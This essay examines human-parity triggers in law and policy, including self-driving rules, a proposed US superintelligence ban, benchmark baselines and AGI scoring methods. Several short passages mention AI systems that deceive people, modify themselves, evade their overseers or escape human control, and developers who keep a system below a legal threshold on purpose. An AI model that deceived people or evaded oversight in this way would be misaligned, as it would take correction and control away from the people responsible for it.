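# Human parity as a legal and policy trigger, and where it breaks down

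## What a human-parity trigger is

A United Nations regulation would allow a car to drive itself if it is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A bill that two members of the US Congress unveiled in September 2026 would ban artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Although one permits and the other bans, both attach a legal consequence to a machine performing as well as a person. Rules with this structure are human-parity triggers. They appear in statutes, technical standards, commercial contracts and AI companies' own safety policies. Parity here concerns only performance, so a car can qualify without seeing, thinking or getting tired the way a person does.

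### The six parts of a trigger

Every human-parity trigger has six parts, even if its drafters didn't write them all down. They are the ability measured, the reference human (the person the rule compares the system with), the aggregation rule (the method that turns results on many tasks into a single yes or no), the body that decides, the evidence that counts, and the consequence. The UN driving rules are a convenient example because their drafters dealt with every part, though some only loosely.

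The ability being compared is driving under specified conditions. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes rules for systems that can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" inside a defined "operational design domain". The task is everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking and signalling. The domain is the conditions for which the manufacturer built the system, including road type, speed limit, weather and light. A car that drives only on dry motorways can therefore reach parity on dry motorways, regardless of how it would perform on a snowy mountain track.

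The drafters chose a "competent and careful human driver" as the reference human. That is a higher standard than the average driver, since a country's crash figures include people who were drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones. But this driver is hypothetical, so there are no collisions to count. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the concept, with allowance for national differences. Each manufacturer would therefore help define the standard its own system has to meet. It could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or use methods based on behaviour, and the proposal doesn't presume that either is better.

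The aggregation rule is the vaguest part. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, lists qualitative requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but finds no numerical pass mark. Instead, the manufacturer submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Suppose a car brakes for a stationary lorry sooner than any person could, but misreads a police officer's hand signals. No formula weighs one against the other, so whoever assesses the safety case has to use judgment.

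Whether a regulator or the manufacturer determines that a vehicle meets the standard depends on the country. In the European Union, Japan and South Korea, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In Canada and the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the global text has no force until the country brings it into domestic law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

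Manufacturers must provide evidence from computer simulation, closed-track tests and trials on real roads, and must show that their simulations are credible. Authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

In countries that require approval before sale, meeting the trigger gives the manufacturer permission to sell the car, and other countries in the scheme recognise that permission. The manufacturer must then report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year, and the cars must have a means of remote shutdown. None of this is binding yet. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the regulation for these countries will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026.

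### Permissive and restrictive triggers

The driving rules are a permissive trigger, because a finding of parity allows something that was forbidden before. A restrictive trigger imposes a duty or a ban once a system reaches parity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes the most severe version, a ban on developing or deploying any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Individuals who tried to get around the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

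A parity test can find parity where there is none or miss it where it exists, and the harm from each error depends on the kind of trigger. Under a permissive trigger, a false finding releases an unsafe system, while a missed finding keeps a safe one off the road, so any crashes it would have prevented still happen. Under a restrictive trigger, a missed finding leaves a dangerous system unregulated, while a false finding shuts down a harmless one that may have been useful.

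Two rules that use the same words can require very different levels of evidence, depending on which mistake does more harm. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that a system has reached parity. If releasing an unsafe car does nine times as much harm as holding back a safe one, a regulator who wants to keep expected harm low should permit the car only if *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 9, or when *p* is above 0.9. If leaving a dangerous system unregulated does nine times as much harm as banning a harmless one, the regulator should impose the ban once *p* × 9 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 1, or when *p* is above 0.1. A system with an even chance of being at human level would therefore fail the test for permission but trigger the ban.

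The ratio of nine is invented, and real regulators seldom have a trustworthy value for *p*. In general, the threshold equals the harm from a false finding divided by the combined harm from a false finding and a missed one. A definition of parity that suits one law may therefore be wrong for another. But Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) found in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on legal definitions of AI, that laws with very different goals often reuse the same wording, whole or with light changes, and that drafters have little insight into the assumptions that come with it.

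Uncertainty about whether a system has reached human parity also affects carmakers and AI developers differently. If nobody can tell whether a car drives as well as a competent person, the manufacturer has no convincing safety case and the car stays off the road. But a simple restrictive trigger lets an AI developer carry on when nobody can tell whether its model has reached human level. The carmaker therefore gains by testing thoroughly and showing how good its system is, while a developer facing a ban gains by testing lightly or emphasizing the tasks its model fails.

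A legislature can correct for this by making developers seek approval first. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would require firms to submit plans to a new federal department before development and obtain its approval before public release. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Regulators could act on those abilities without first deciding whether the system equals a person.

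Whether anyone can undo a mistake matters as much as its size. If a carmaker's system turns out to be less safe than its safety case indicated, the carmaker will see this in its crash reports and can stop the fleet. The sponsors of the superintelligence ban fear a system that people can no longer correct. If they are right, people might discover a missed finding too late to act on it, and the case for acting on weak evidence is much stronger than it is for cars.

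### Why lawmakers compare machines with people

Lawmakers often use a person as the yardstick, rather than a figure such as a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres, partly because traffic codes, licensing rules and the law of negligence already describe what a human being has to do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum behind the driving rules also amended roughly 90 older vehicle regulations so that they would still apply to automated vehicles, including those without traditional driver controls. Requiring a machine to meet the standard already set for human drivers lets lawmakers keep much of the existing law. It also avoids tying the law to a particular sensor or program, which is presumably why the proposed driving guidance calls the competent driver a "technology-neutral comparator".

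The first legal definition of AI in Congress, which Cavello and colleagues trace to a defence act of 2018, already compared machines with people. It covers, among other things, systems for tasks that require "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". This is not yet a parity trigger, because it sets no level of performance, and even a chess program that plays badly could fall within it. But it does show how readily drafters define AI by comparing it with people.

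Voters can also understand the comparison. Most have an opinion about machines that are smarter than the people who made them, even though few could judge whether a limit on computing power is too high. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Sanders asking whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control" once it is smarter than human beings.

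That remark suggests another reason, which is that human level looks like the point at which a machine can replace human judgment or escape it. An employer can hand over a job once the machine does it as well as the worker. A supervisor may no longer be able to check a machine that reasons better than they do. But these points need not coincide. A system could be good enough at deception or hacking to evade its overseers but still be worse than most people at ordinary office work. The Sanders-Casar bill partly accounts for this. According to its summary, the ban also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", a test that doesn't compare the system with people.

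The argument from existing law is the best of these, but it supports narrow triggers much better than broad ones. Courts and licensing authorities have long experience of what a competent driver does, while no body of law describes what counts as competent thinking in general.

### General intelligence, superintelligence and uneven ability

The broad triggers rely on two terms that AI researchers and companies also use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, although the exact wording varies between documents. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it mainly as systems that do most economically valuable work, across many fields, at least as well as people. Surveys of experts often use a stricter idea, machines that outperform people at every task.

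Small differences of this sort have large effects. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines better than people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A legislator might call both milestones "human level", yet the forecasts were 69 years apart, partly because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for some, but by no means all, of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive. They recommend that governments use concrete indicators to decide when to revise their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own.

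Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, a stage beyond AGI. Some bills set a lower threshold. The "match or exceed" wording in the Sanders-Casar summary would cover a system that only equals people, which is usually called AGI. Cappelletti's account of the bill, from the day the sponsors unveiled it, uses only "exceeds." Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that also sets the threshold at matching or exceeding people across most domains, but adds other traits, including the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. Readers have to check how each bill defines superintelligence, since the definition may differ from the everyday meaning.

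Other laws avoid the human comparison by applying to frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Several of these laws identify such models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Cavello and colleagues compare the European Union's compute thresholds with its rule that an online platform counts as "very large" at 45 million monthly users. Both rules rely on quantities that officials can count. A developer can total a model's operations without recruiting people for comparison, but the total measures only what went into training, so two models with equal totals may differ a good deal in what they can do.

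Counting operations is appealing because the main doubt about human-parity triggers is that ability is not a single quantity. AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. A system that beats the reference human on seven tasks out of ten and loses on the other three has reached parity if parity means most tasks, but not if it means every task. Under a phrase like "a broad range", officials could defend either answer. Averaging the scores does not solve the problem, because a very large lead in arithmetic could lift the mean above human level even if the system cannot follow directions to a train station.

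## How performance is compared with people

Any claim that a system has reached human level depends on a human baseline, meaning the measured results of people on the same task under stated conditions. Whoever runs the test has to recruit people, pick the tasks, set the time limit, decide which tools people may use, mark the answers and judge how many people and questions are enough. A statutory phrase such as "most domains" specifies none of this, so the tester decides, and each choice can turn a pass into a fail.

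Often nobody has measured how well people do on the same test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks (standard tests for AI) for answering questions about pictures. They found that 52 gave no human score and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested.

### Choosing the people

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the relevant field average about 70%, while leading models score 85 to 88%. Those models are above human level whether they are compared with experts or with ordinary adults. But a system that scored 50% would be well below the experts and far above an ordinary adult, who could do little more than guess, so whether it had reached human level would depend on which of them the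 rule named.

Some testers compare AI with the best person tested rather than the average one. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, used 24 specialists, each paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two specialists attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. On average, the best of *n* people drawn at random from a group ranks at the *n*/(*n* + 1) point of that group, which is the 67th percentile for two people and about the 91st for ten. Having more experts attempt each task therefore raises the baseline, even if the experts are no more skilled.

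*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build working AI agents, also had two people attempt each task. The AI system did worse than the stronger person on most tasks, but across all the attempts neither side was consistently ahead. With only two people per task, one unusually good or bad participant could reverse the result for that task.

A team sets an even higher bar, and how much higher depends on how its members combine their answers. Suppose three people each get 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, independently of one another. If they vote, they get about 65% right. If they can recognise a correct answer whenever one of them finds it, they get about 94% right. A system that scores 80% beats each person and the team that votes, but not the team that can recognise correct answers.

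Researchers often test whoever is easy to find, such as graduate students, colleagues or paid online workers. Romero and colleagues propose to correct for this by putting every question on a scale based on the world's population. If *p* is the proportion of people who would answer a question correctly, the question's level is −log(*p*), with the base of the logarithm set separately for each ability. With a base of 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Since nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, they have a language model estimate *p* from the results of a narrower group and a description of the people in it. Their best prompts predicted known results with low error, but a regulator might hesitate to let one AI system estimate the human standard for another. The world's population is also the wrong reference for many triggers. For example, it includes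 people who have never driven, whose scores are irrelevant to a rule about competent drivers.

### Tasks, time and tools

Kang and colleagues measured how much testing conditions alone can change a human baseline. They took 960 questions about pictures from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and collected responses from 153 people. Pictures appeared either for 80 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move around them, or for as long as the person wanted. The question came either before or after the picture.

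People got 67% right when they had only a glimpse of the material and saw the question afterwards, and 81% when they read the question first and then took their time. Kang and colleagues tested 20 models on the same questions. Thirteen scored above 67%, but only six scored above 81%. Whether the other seven count as better than people therefore depends on how the people were tested.

Screen size also affects human scores. The published human score on V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, is 99%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 61% on a sample of its questions, even in the most favourable condition and with two answers to choose from. They couldn't zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see. On one such question, 13 of the 14 models that read the picture and the question together answered correctly, compared with no more than 40% of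 people in any condition. The display may explain that gap better than people's eyesight or intelligence. Kang and colleagues recommend that testers show the question first, let people look for as long as they like, and either allow zooming or label the human score as limited by the display. For a legal trigger, it makes sense to test people under the conditions in which they actually do the work.

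Testers also have to decide whether people may use AI. *AppSci-Bench* gave its participants an AI coding assistant and a loose limit of four hours. *TasteVal* gave people and AI systems the same coding assistant but barred people from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind proposal for levels of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) suggest that the right comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver with modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. This is a reasonable choice, but it gives the law a standard that keeps changing. A person who may use AI improves whenever the AI does, so a system could keep improving without ever matching the person it is compared with.

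In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that this resembles calling someone more intelligent for having a calculator. They also recommend keeping the questions private, since a model may have seen public ones during training, and including tasks that people find easy but AI finds hard. Testing only with exam questions would make most models look closer to human level than they are.

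### The speech and translation claims

In 2016, researchers at Microsoft announced that their speech-recognition system had reached human parity, making about as many mistakes as professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations. They measured the proportion of wrong words, so a wrong article counted as much as a wrong name. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) claimed parity for Microsoft's translation system, defining it as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored single sentences in random order.

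Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed professional translators human and machine translations of the same text side by side. When the translators judged which version better conveyed the meaning of a single sentence, they chose the human one in 86 of 189 cases, excluding ties, which is not a significant difference. When they judged whole articles, they chose the human version in 104 of 178 cases, a significant preference. In one article, the machine had translated the name of an app in three different ways, which nobody could notice when reading one sentence at a time.

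*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) reports that half of the Chinese sentences in the test material were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. The machine scored slightly but not significantly higher than the human translators on those sentences, while the human translators were significantly better on text originally written in Chinese.

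The choice of judges also affected the result. For text originally written in Chinese, two professional translators rated the human translations well above the machine translations, at 2.25 against 1.20 on a relative scale. Three bilingual researchers with no translation training rated them closer together, at 1.32 against 0.94, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. Under Microsoft's definition, a regulator would have found parity using the researchers' ratings but not the professionals'.

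Both re-tests used few judges, who often disagreed. But the two teams worked separately and used somewhat different methods, and both found that judges who could see the context still rated the human translations as better. Their agreement is enough to overturn the claim of human parity, though only for a 2018 system that translated each sentence on its own.

Another weakness of Microsoft's definition was that a small study could pass more easily than a large one. In Läubli and colleagues' study, professionals preferred the human version of whole articles 58% of the time. With only 40 judgements, the same preference wouldn't have been statistically significant, and the machine would still have counted as reaching parity. Testers can avoid this by testing for non-inferiority, which means showing that the system is not worse than people by more than a margin fixed in advance. A study too small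 to show this then counts as a fail, which is the cautious result when parity would permit a system's use, but not when it would trigger a ban.

Toral and colleagues complained that the original paper gave no details of how it had selected its judges or how well they knew the languages. Later checklists call for this sort of information, including one for human baselines that Wei and colleagues published in 2025. Romero and colleagues summarise the criticism that accompanied it, which was that existing baselines often relied on small or convenient samples, tested people and models on different questions, and left out any estimate of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, requires reports to include the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI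 tests. If there is no human baseline, the developer has to explain why.

Burnell and colleagues' 2026 protocol goes further, calling for a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, the same instructions and tools for people and machines, and an outside audit of both the tasks and the results. Meeting this standard would be expensive, and voluntary baselines will seldom meet it. The expense is much easier to justify for a law that can shut down a product or a company than for an ordinary research paper.

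### Turning many results into one answer

Suppose that the testers have done all this well and have results for *n* tasks. Let *s*ᵢ be the system's performance on task *i* divided by the reference human's, so that 1 means parity. There are at least five plausible aggregation rules:

- Arithmetic mean: (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*
- Geometric mean: (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)
- Minimum: the smallest of *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ
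- Share at parity: the number of tasks with *s*ᵢ ≥ 1, divided by *n*
- Value-weighted share: the sum of *w*ᵢ over the tasks with *s*ᵢ ≥ 1, where *w*ᵢ is the share of total value, such as wages, that task *i* accounts for

The following table applies the first four to some invented systems with ten tasks each.

| Scores on the ten tasks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Share at parity |
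|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on all ten | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 1.0 on five, 0.2 on five | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 5.0 on one, 0.5 on nine | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 10% |
| As above, but capped at 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 10% |

The even system in the first row and the jagged one in the second have the same arithmetic mean. The even system is closer to human level by the geometric mean and the minimum, but the jagged one is far ahead by the share at parity, since it matches people on half of the tasks and the even system matches them on none. Which system is closer to human level therefore depends on the rule chosen.

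The third system is almost at human level by the arithmetic mean, although it performs half as well as a person on nine tasks out of ten. If its best score rose from 5.0 to 5.5, the mean would reach 1. Capping every score at human level prevents this, so a drafter who uses the arithmetic mean should almost certainly include a cap.

Even the individual scores depend on what the testers count. If a person gets 80% of answers right and a system gets 90%, the system's ratio is 1.125 when testers count correct answers. If they count errors, the system's ratio for the same answers is 2, because the person makes twice as many.

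Very high scores don't inflate the share of tasks at parity, but this measure counts a near miss as a complete failure. It also depends on how finely the testers divide the work. If the jagged system's five strong tasks were all kinds of arithmetic and the testers merged them into one, its share would fall from 50% to one in six. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) includes a rule of this kind, in which an agent reaches one of the levels of generality when it can operate across the majority of human cognitive task domains. Anyone applying that rule has to decide what counts as one domain.

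Weighting tasks by value makes it matter less how work is divided into tasks, because splitting a task also splits its weight. The result then depends on the weights. The jagged system's value-weighted share is 80% if its five strong tasks account for 80% of wages, but 20% if they account for 20%. Wages can also change in response to AI. A task that machines do cheaply may soon pay less, which would reduce its weight and make the system appear further from human parity.

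*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a strict version of the minimum rule. A system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family of tests clears a threshold. This is hard to pass by accident, so it suits a permissive trigger. Under a restrictive trigger, a developer could easily exploit the rule by leaving one ability weak, which would keep the system below the level indefinitely.

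### A score for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to give AGI a numerical score, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score is an arithmetic mean across ten domains of cognition. The domains draw on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Three of them concern memory, namely working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. The other seven are vision, hearing, speed, mathematics, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, and reading and writing. Each domain contributes at most 10 points, however exceptional the AI's skill in it.

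OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 9 points for general knowledge. It got only 3 points for speed, and it got none for long-term memory storage because it couldn't retain what it learned from one conversation to the next.

These scores are now out of date. The 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested include one from OpenAI's later GPT-6 family, which beat people at picture questions even when the people took their time. But the older scores are still used. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, takes its figures for a frontier model from Hendrycks and colleagues' table. A regulator who relied on that table would be judging last year's technology.

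*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the one by Hendrycks and colleagues highly for specifying its reference human. That seems a little generous. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, and that by "well-educated" they don't mean having a college degree, so many graduates might fall short. The system also earns points for tasks that graders judge it has completed, rather than being compared with a measured sample of adults. Graders can differ, and even the published totals have varied slightly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, which announced the definition, gave GPT-5 58%. A one-point difference doesn't matter at that level, but it would for a system scoring near 90% if a ban began there.

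The equal weights are also open to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90% for speed and zero for memory storage would still earn 9 points from those two domains, even if its lack of memory made it hard to call generally intelligent. If memory storage made up 30% of the total and the other nine domains split the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores alongside the total.

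Researchers also disagree about whether to test a model with tools that make up for its weaknesses. A developer can partly make up for a model's poor memory by giving it a search tool or letting it reread a huge amount of text. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as hiding a weakness, while Burnell and colleagues would test the system with its built-in tools. The choice should depend on the purpose of the law. An employer who replaces a worker with an AI system won't care whether the system remembers a file or looks it up, so a trigger concerned with jobs should count what the system can do with the tool.

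Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean itself, because it lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. Fourati replaces it with a family of generalised means:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. Setting *p* to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is even lower when scores are uneven, and as *p* goes to negative infinity the result approaches the minimum score. GPT-5 scores 58% at *p* = 1, 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and 0% at both −0.5 and −1. Averaged over *p* from −1 to 1, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

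The 16% figure depends heavily on how zeros are treated. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make the whole result zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with one-millionth of human level. Using one-hundredth would give about 39%. No test could distinguish between these two levels of memory, but the choice between them would produce very different legal results.

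Small improvements in the weakest domain have a similar effect. Fourati simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except for a memory-storage score of 30%. The arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. Fourati argues that the score should be this sensitive, because a severe weakness can hold back everything else. As support, he notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities.

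Fourati's recalculation shows that scores are combined twice, first within each domain and then across domains. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is an average of its scores on several skills, including a zero for adapting to unstated rules. A weighted geometric mean of the same scores gives 19%. A law that specified how to combine the domain scores but not how to calculate each one would leave much of the decision to the tester.

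If a law caps every score at human level and sets the pass mark at 100%, however, the choice of rule doesn't affect whether a system passes. The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the minimum and the share at parity can each equal 1 only if every capped score equals 1. Hendrycks and Fourati disagree about how far GPT-5 was from AGI, but they would therefore agree about when a system had reached it. The choice of rule matters if the pass mark is lower. At 90%, a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would pass by the arithmetic mean but score zero by the geometric mean.

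### Percentile levels

Morris and colleagues rank systems against people instead of giving them a single total. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone, including on tasks no person can do, for which there is no human baseline. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks.

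They decline to say how many tasks count as "most". They expect the proportion to be very high but probably below 100%, since people also have gaps in their abilities. That is reasonable for a research proposal, but a lawmaker needs a figure to decide whether a system with uneven abilities passes.

The people used for comparison also change from task to task. Percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's written English with that of people fluent and literate in English. No one person matches the median translator, chemist and programmer, let alone the median skilled adult at most tasks. A system at the Competent level would therefore have a much broader range than any individual, although the level's name suggests something more modest.

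Burnell and colleagues would compare systems with the same broad sample of adults on every task. A system that translated Chinese as well as the median professional translator would rank near the top of that sample, because most adults can't translate Chinese at all. Morris and colleagues would put the same system at the 50th percentile. A law that said only "the 50th percentile of human performance" could refer to either comparison.

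One protocol gives a system a separate percentile for each of ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. It describes a system above the median on all ten as able to match at least half of the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, so the real proportion is higher, though still below half. A trigger that required above-median performance on every faculty would therefore set a standard that most people do not meet.

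## Driving: permission for systems at least as safe as a competent human driver

The rules for self-driving cars compare the car with a competent and careful human driver, rather than with a percentile of human performance. Nobody can recruit and test this hypothetical driver, and regulators have largely left open what evidence shows that a car is as safe.

### What the UN rules require

In June 2026 a UN vehicle-standards forum voted for two texts with largely the same content. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty on vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States and China. The global regulation now exists, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), while Regulation 185 remains a draft until the objection period ends in late January 2027.

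Both texts cover cars that let the driver stop watching the road, even if the car may ask the driver to take over again, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They do not cover driver aids such as adaptive cruise control.

The April 2026 draft of Regulation 185 requires, "as a general concept", that an automated driving system's safety be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's Department for Transport, quotes the full sentence. The draft doesn't specify how quickly this driver reacts or how often they crash.

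Much of the regulation therefore concerns the manufacturer, which must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards from the first design until the last car leaves the road. Auditors must inspect that system. After launch, the manufacturer must keep checking whether the cars perform as predicted in its safety case. Each car must also carry a recorder so that investigators can see what the system did before a crash, according to UN News. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

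A manufacturer can tune a car to pass a fixed list of tests, and no list covers everything that happens on a road. But without fixed tests, two authorities can read the same safety case and reach different conclusions. The drafters are still working on this problem. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and some instructions match no requirement.

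Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published its own method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). The method sorts the criteria a car must meet by how severe a crash could be, the car's role in the conflict, and whether the criterion concerns single events or the whole fleet. A company using this method can set a stricter limit for crashes its cars start than for crashes in which they respond to someone else's mistake. The UN texts allow this distinction but don't require it.

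### The British Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same human benchmark. The transport secretary may authorise a car only if it can drive itself "safely and legally", and must pay particular regard to a statement of safety principles when judging this. The Act requires the statement to aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for the country's roads to be safer than they would be without those cars.

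A fleet could match a careful driver without making the roads safer, and the reverse is also possible. If driverless taxis crash 20% less per mile but are so cheap that people travel 30% further by car, crashes rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Cars that drove slightly better than the average person would make the roads safer but still be less safe than a careful driver.

The Department for Transport published a draft statement in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. The draft sets a minimum standard of equivalence with careful and competent drivers and lists ten principles. Among other things, cars should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, respond to the emergency services and stay within the conditions their makers designed them for.

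Nearly all of these principles describe behaviour, partly because most people think of good driving that way. Members of the public at six workshops could readily say what a careful driver does, but seldom mentioned crash rates. British officials have also adapted the framework that driving examiners use for learners to suit automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific reference human for lane-keeping systems, a driver skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Testers could measure the performance of real drivers who meet that standard.

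The department reasons that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This is the weakest step in its argument. An examiner can pass a learner after a short drive because the examiner already knows a lot about people, including that the learner knows what a child is and doesn't want to hit one. An hour of good driving by a computer gives much less reason to expect good driving in situations it has never encountered.

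Some respondents asked for a numerical standard instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department declined because British trials will be too small to give statistically meaningful results for some years, police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures arrive only after the minister has had to decide. Under the draft, the human data in any comparison a manufacturer offers should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This rules out a simple comparison with national crash statistics.

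### The careful driver as a calculation

UN Regulation No. 157, an older and narrower rule, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, originally at no more than 60 km/h. In situations the regulation doesn't specify in detail, the car must reduce risks at least as far as "a competent and careful human driver" could, according to the original text reposted by Lexploria. An annex describes that driver as a numerical model that engineers can run on a computer. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the logic is that an automated car should avoid a collision wherever a careful and competent person could.

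For a car cutting in from the next lane, the model driver has these values:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Notices the other car | once it is 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane |
| Judges the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| Reacts and starts to brake | 0.75 seconds |
| Builds up to full braking | 0.6 seconds |
| Brakes at full force | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |

Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and a car doing a steady 33 km/h starts to cut in ahead of it. The gap closes at 27 km/h, or 7.5 metres per second. The model driver spends 1.15 seconds judging and reacting, during which the gap shrinks by 8.6 m. While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 4.0 m and the difference in speed falls to 5.2 m/s. Full braking removes the remaining speed difference within another 1.8 m, because 5.2² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 1.8. The model driver therefore needs about 14.5 m. If the gap was larger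 than that when the other car began to drift, a crash counts as preventable.

More than half of that distance goes by before the model driver brakes. A computer that braked just as hard, but without the 1.15-second reaction delay, would need only 5.8 m. If the other car cut in 10 m ahead, the computer could avoid it, while the model driver would hit it at a relative speed of about 26 km/h. A rule based only on the model would excuse an automated car that crashed in this situation, even though a machine could easily have avoided the crash.

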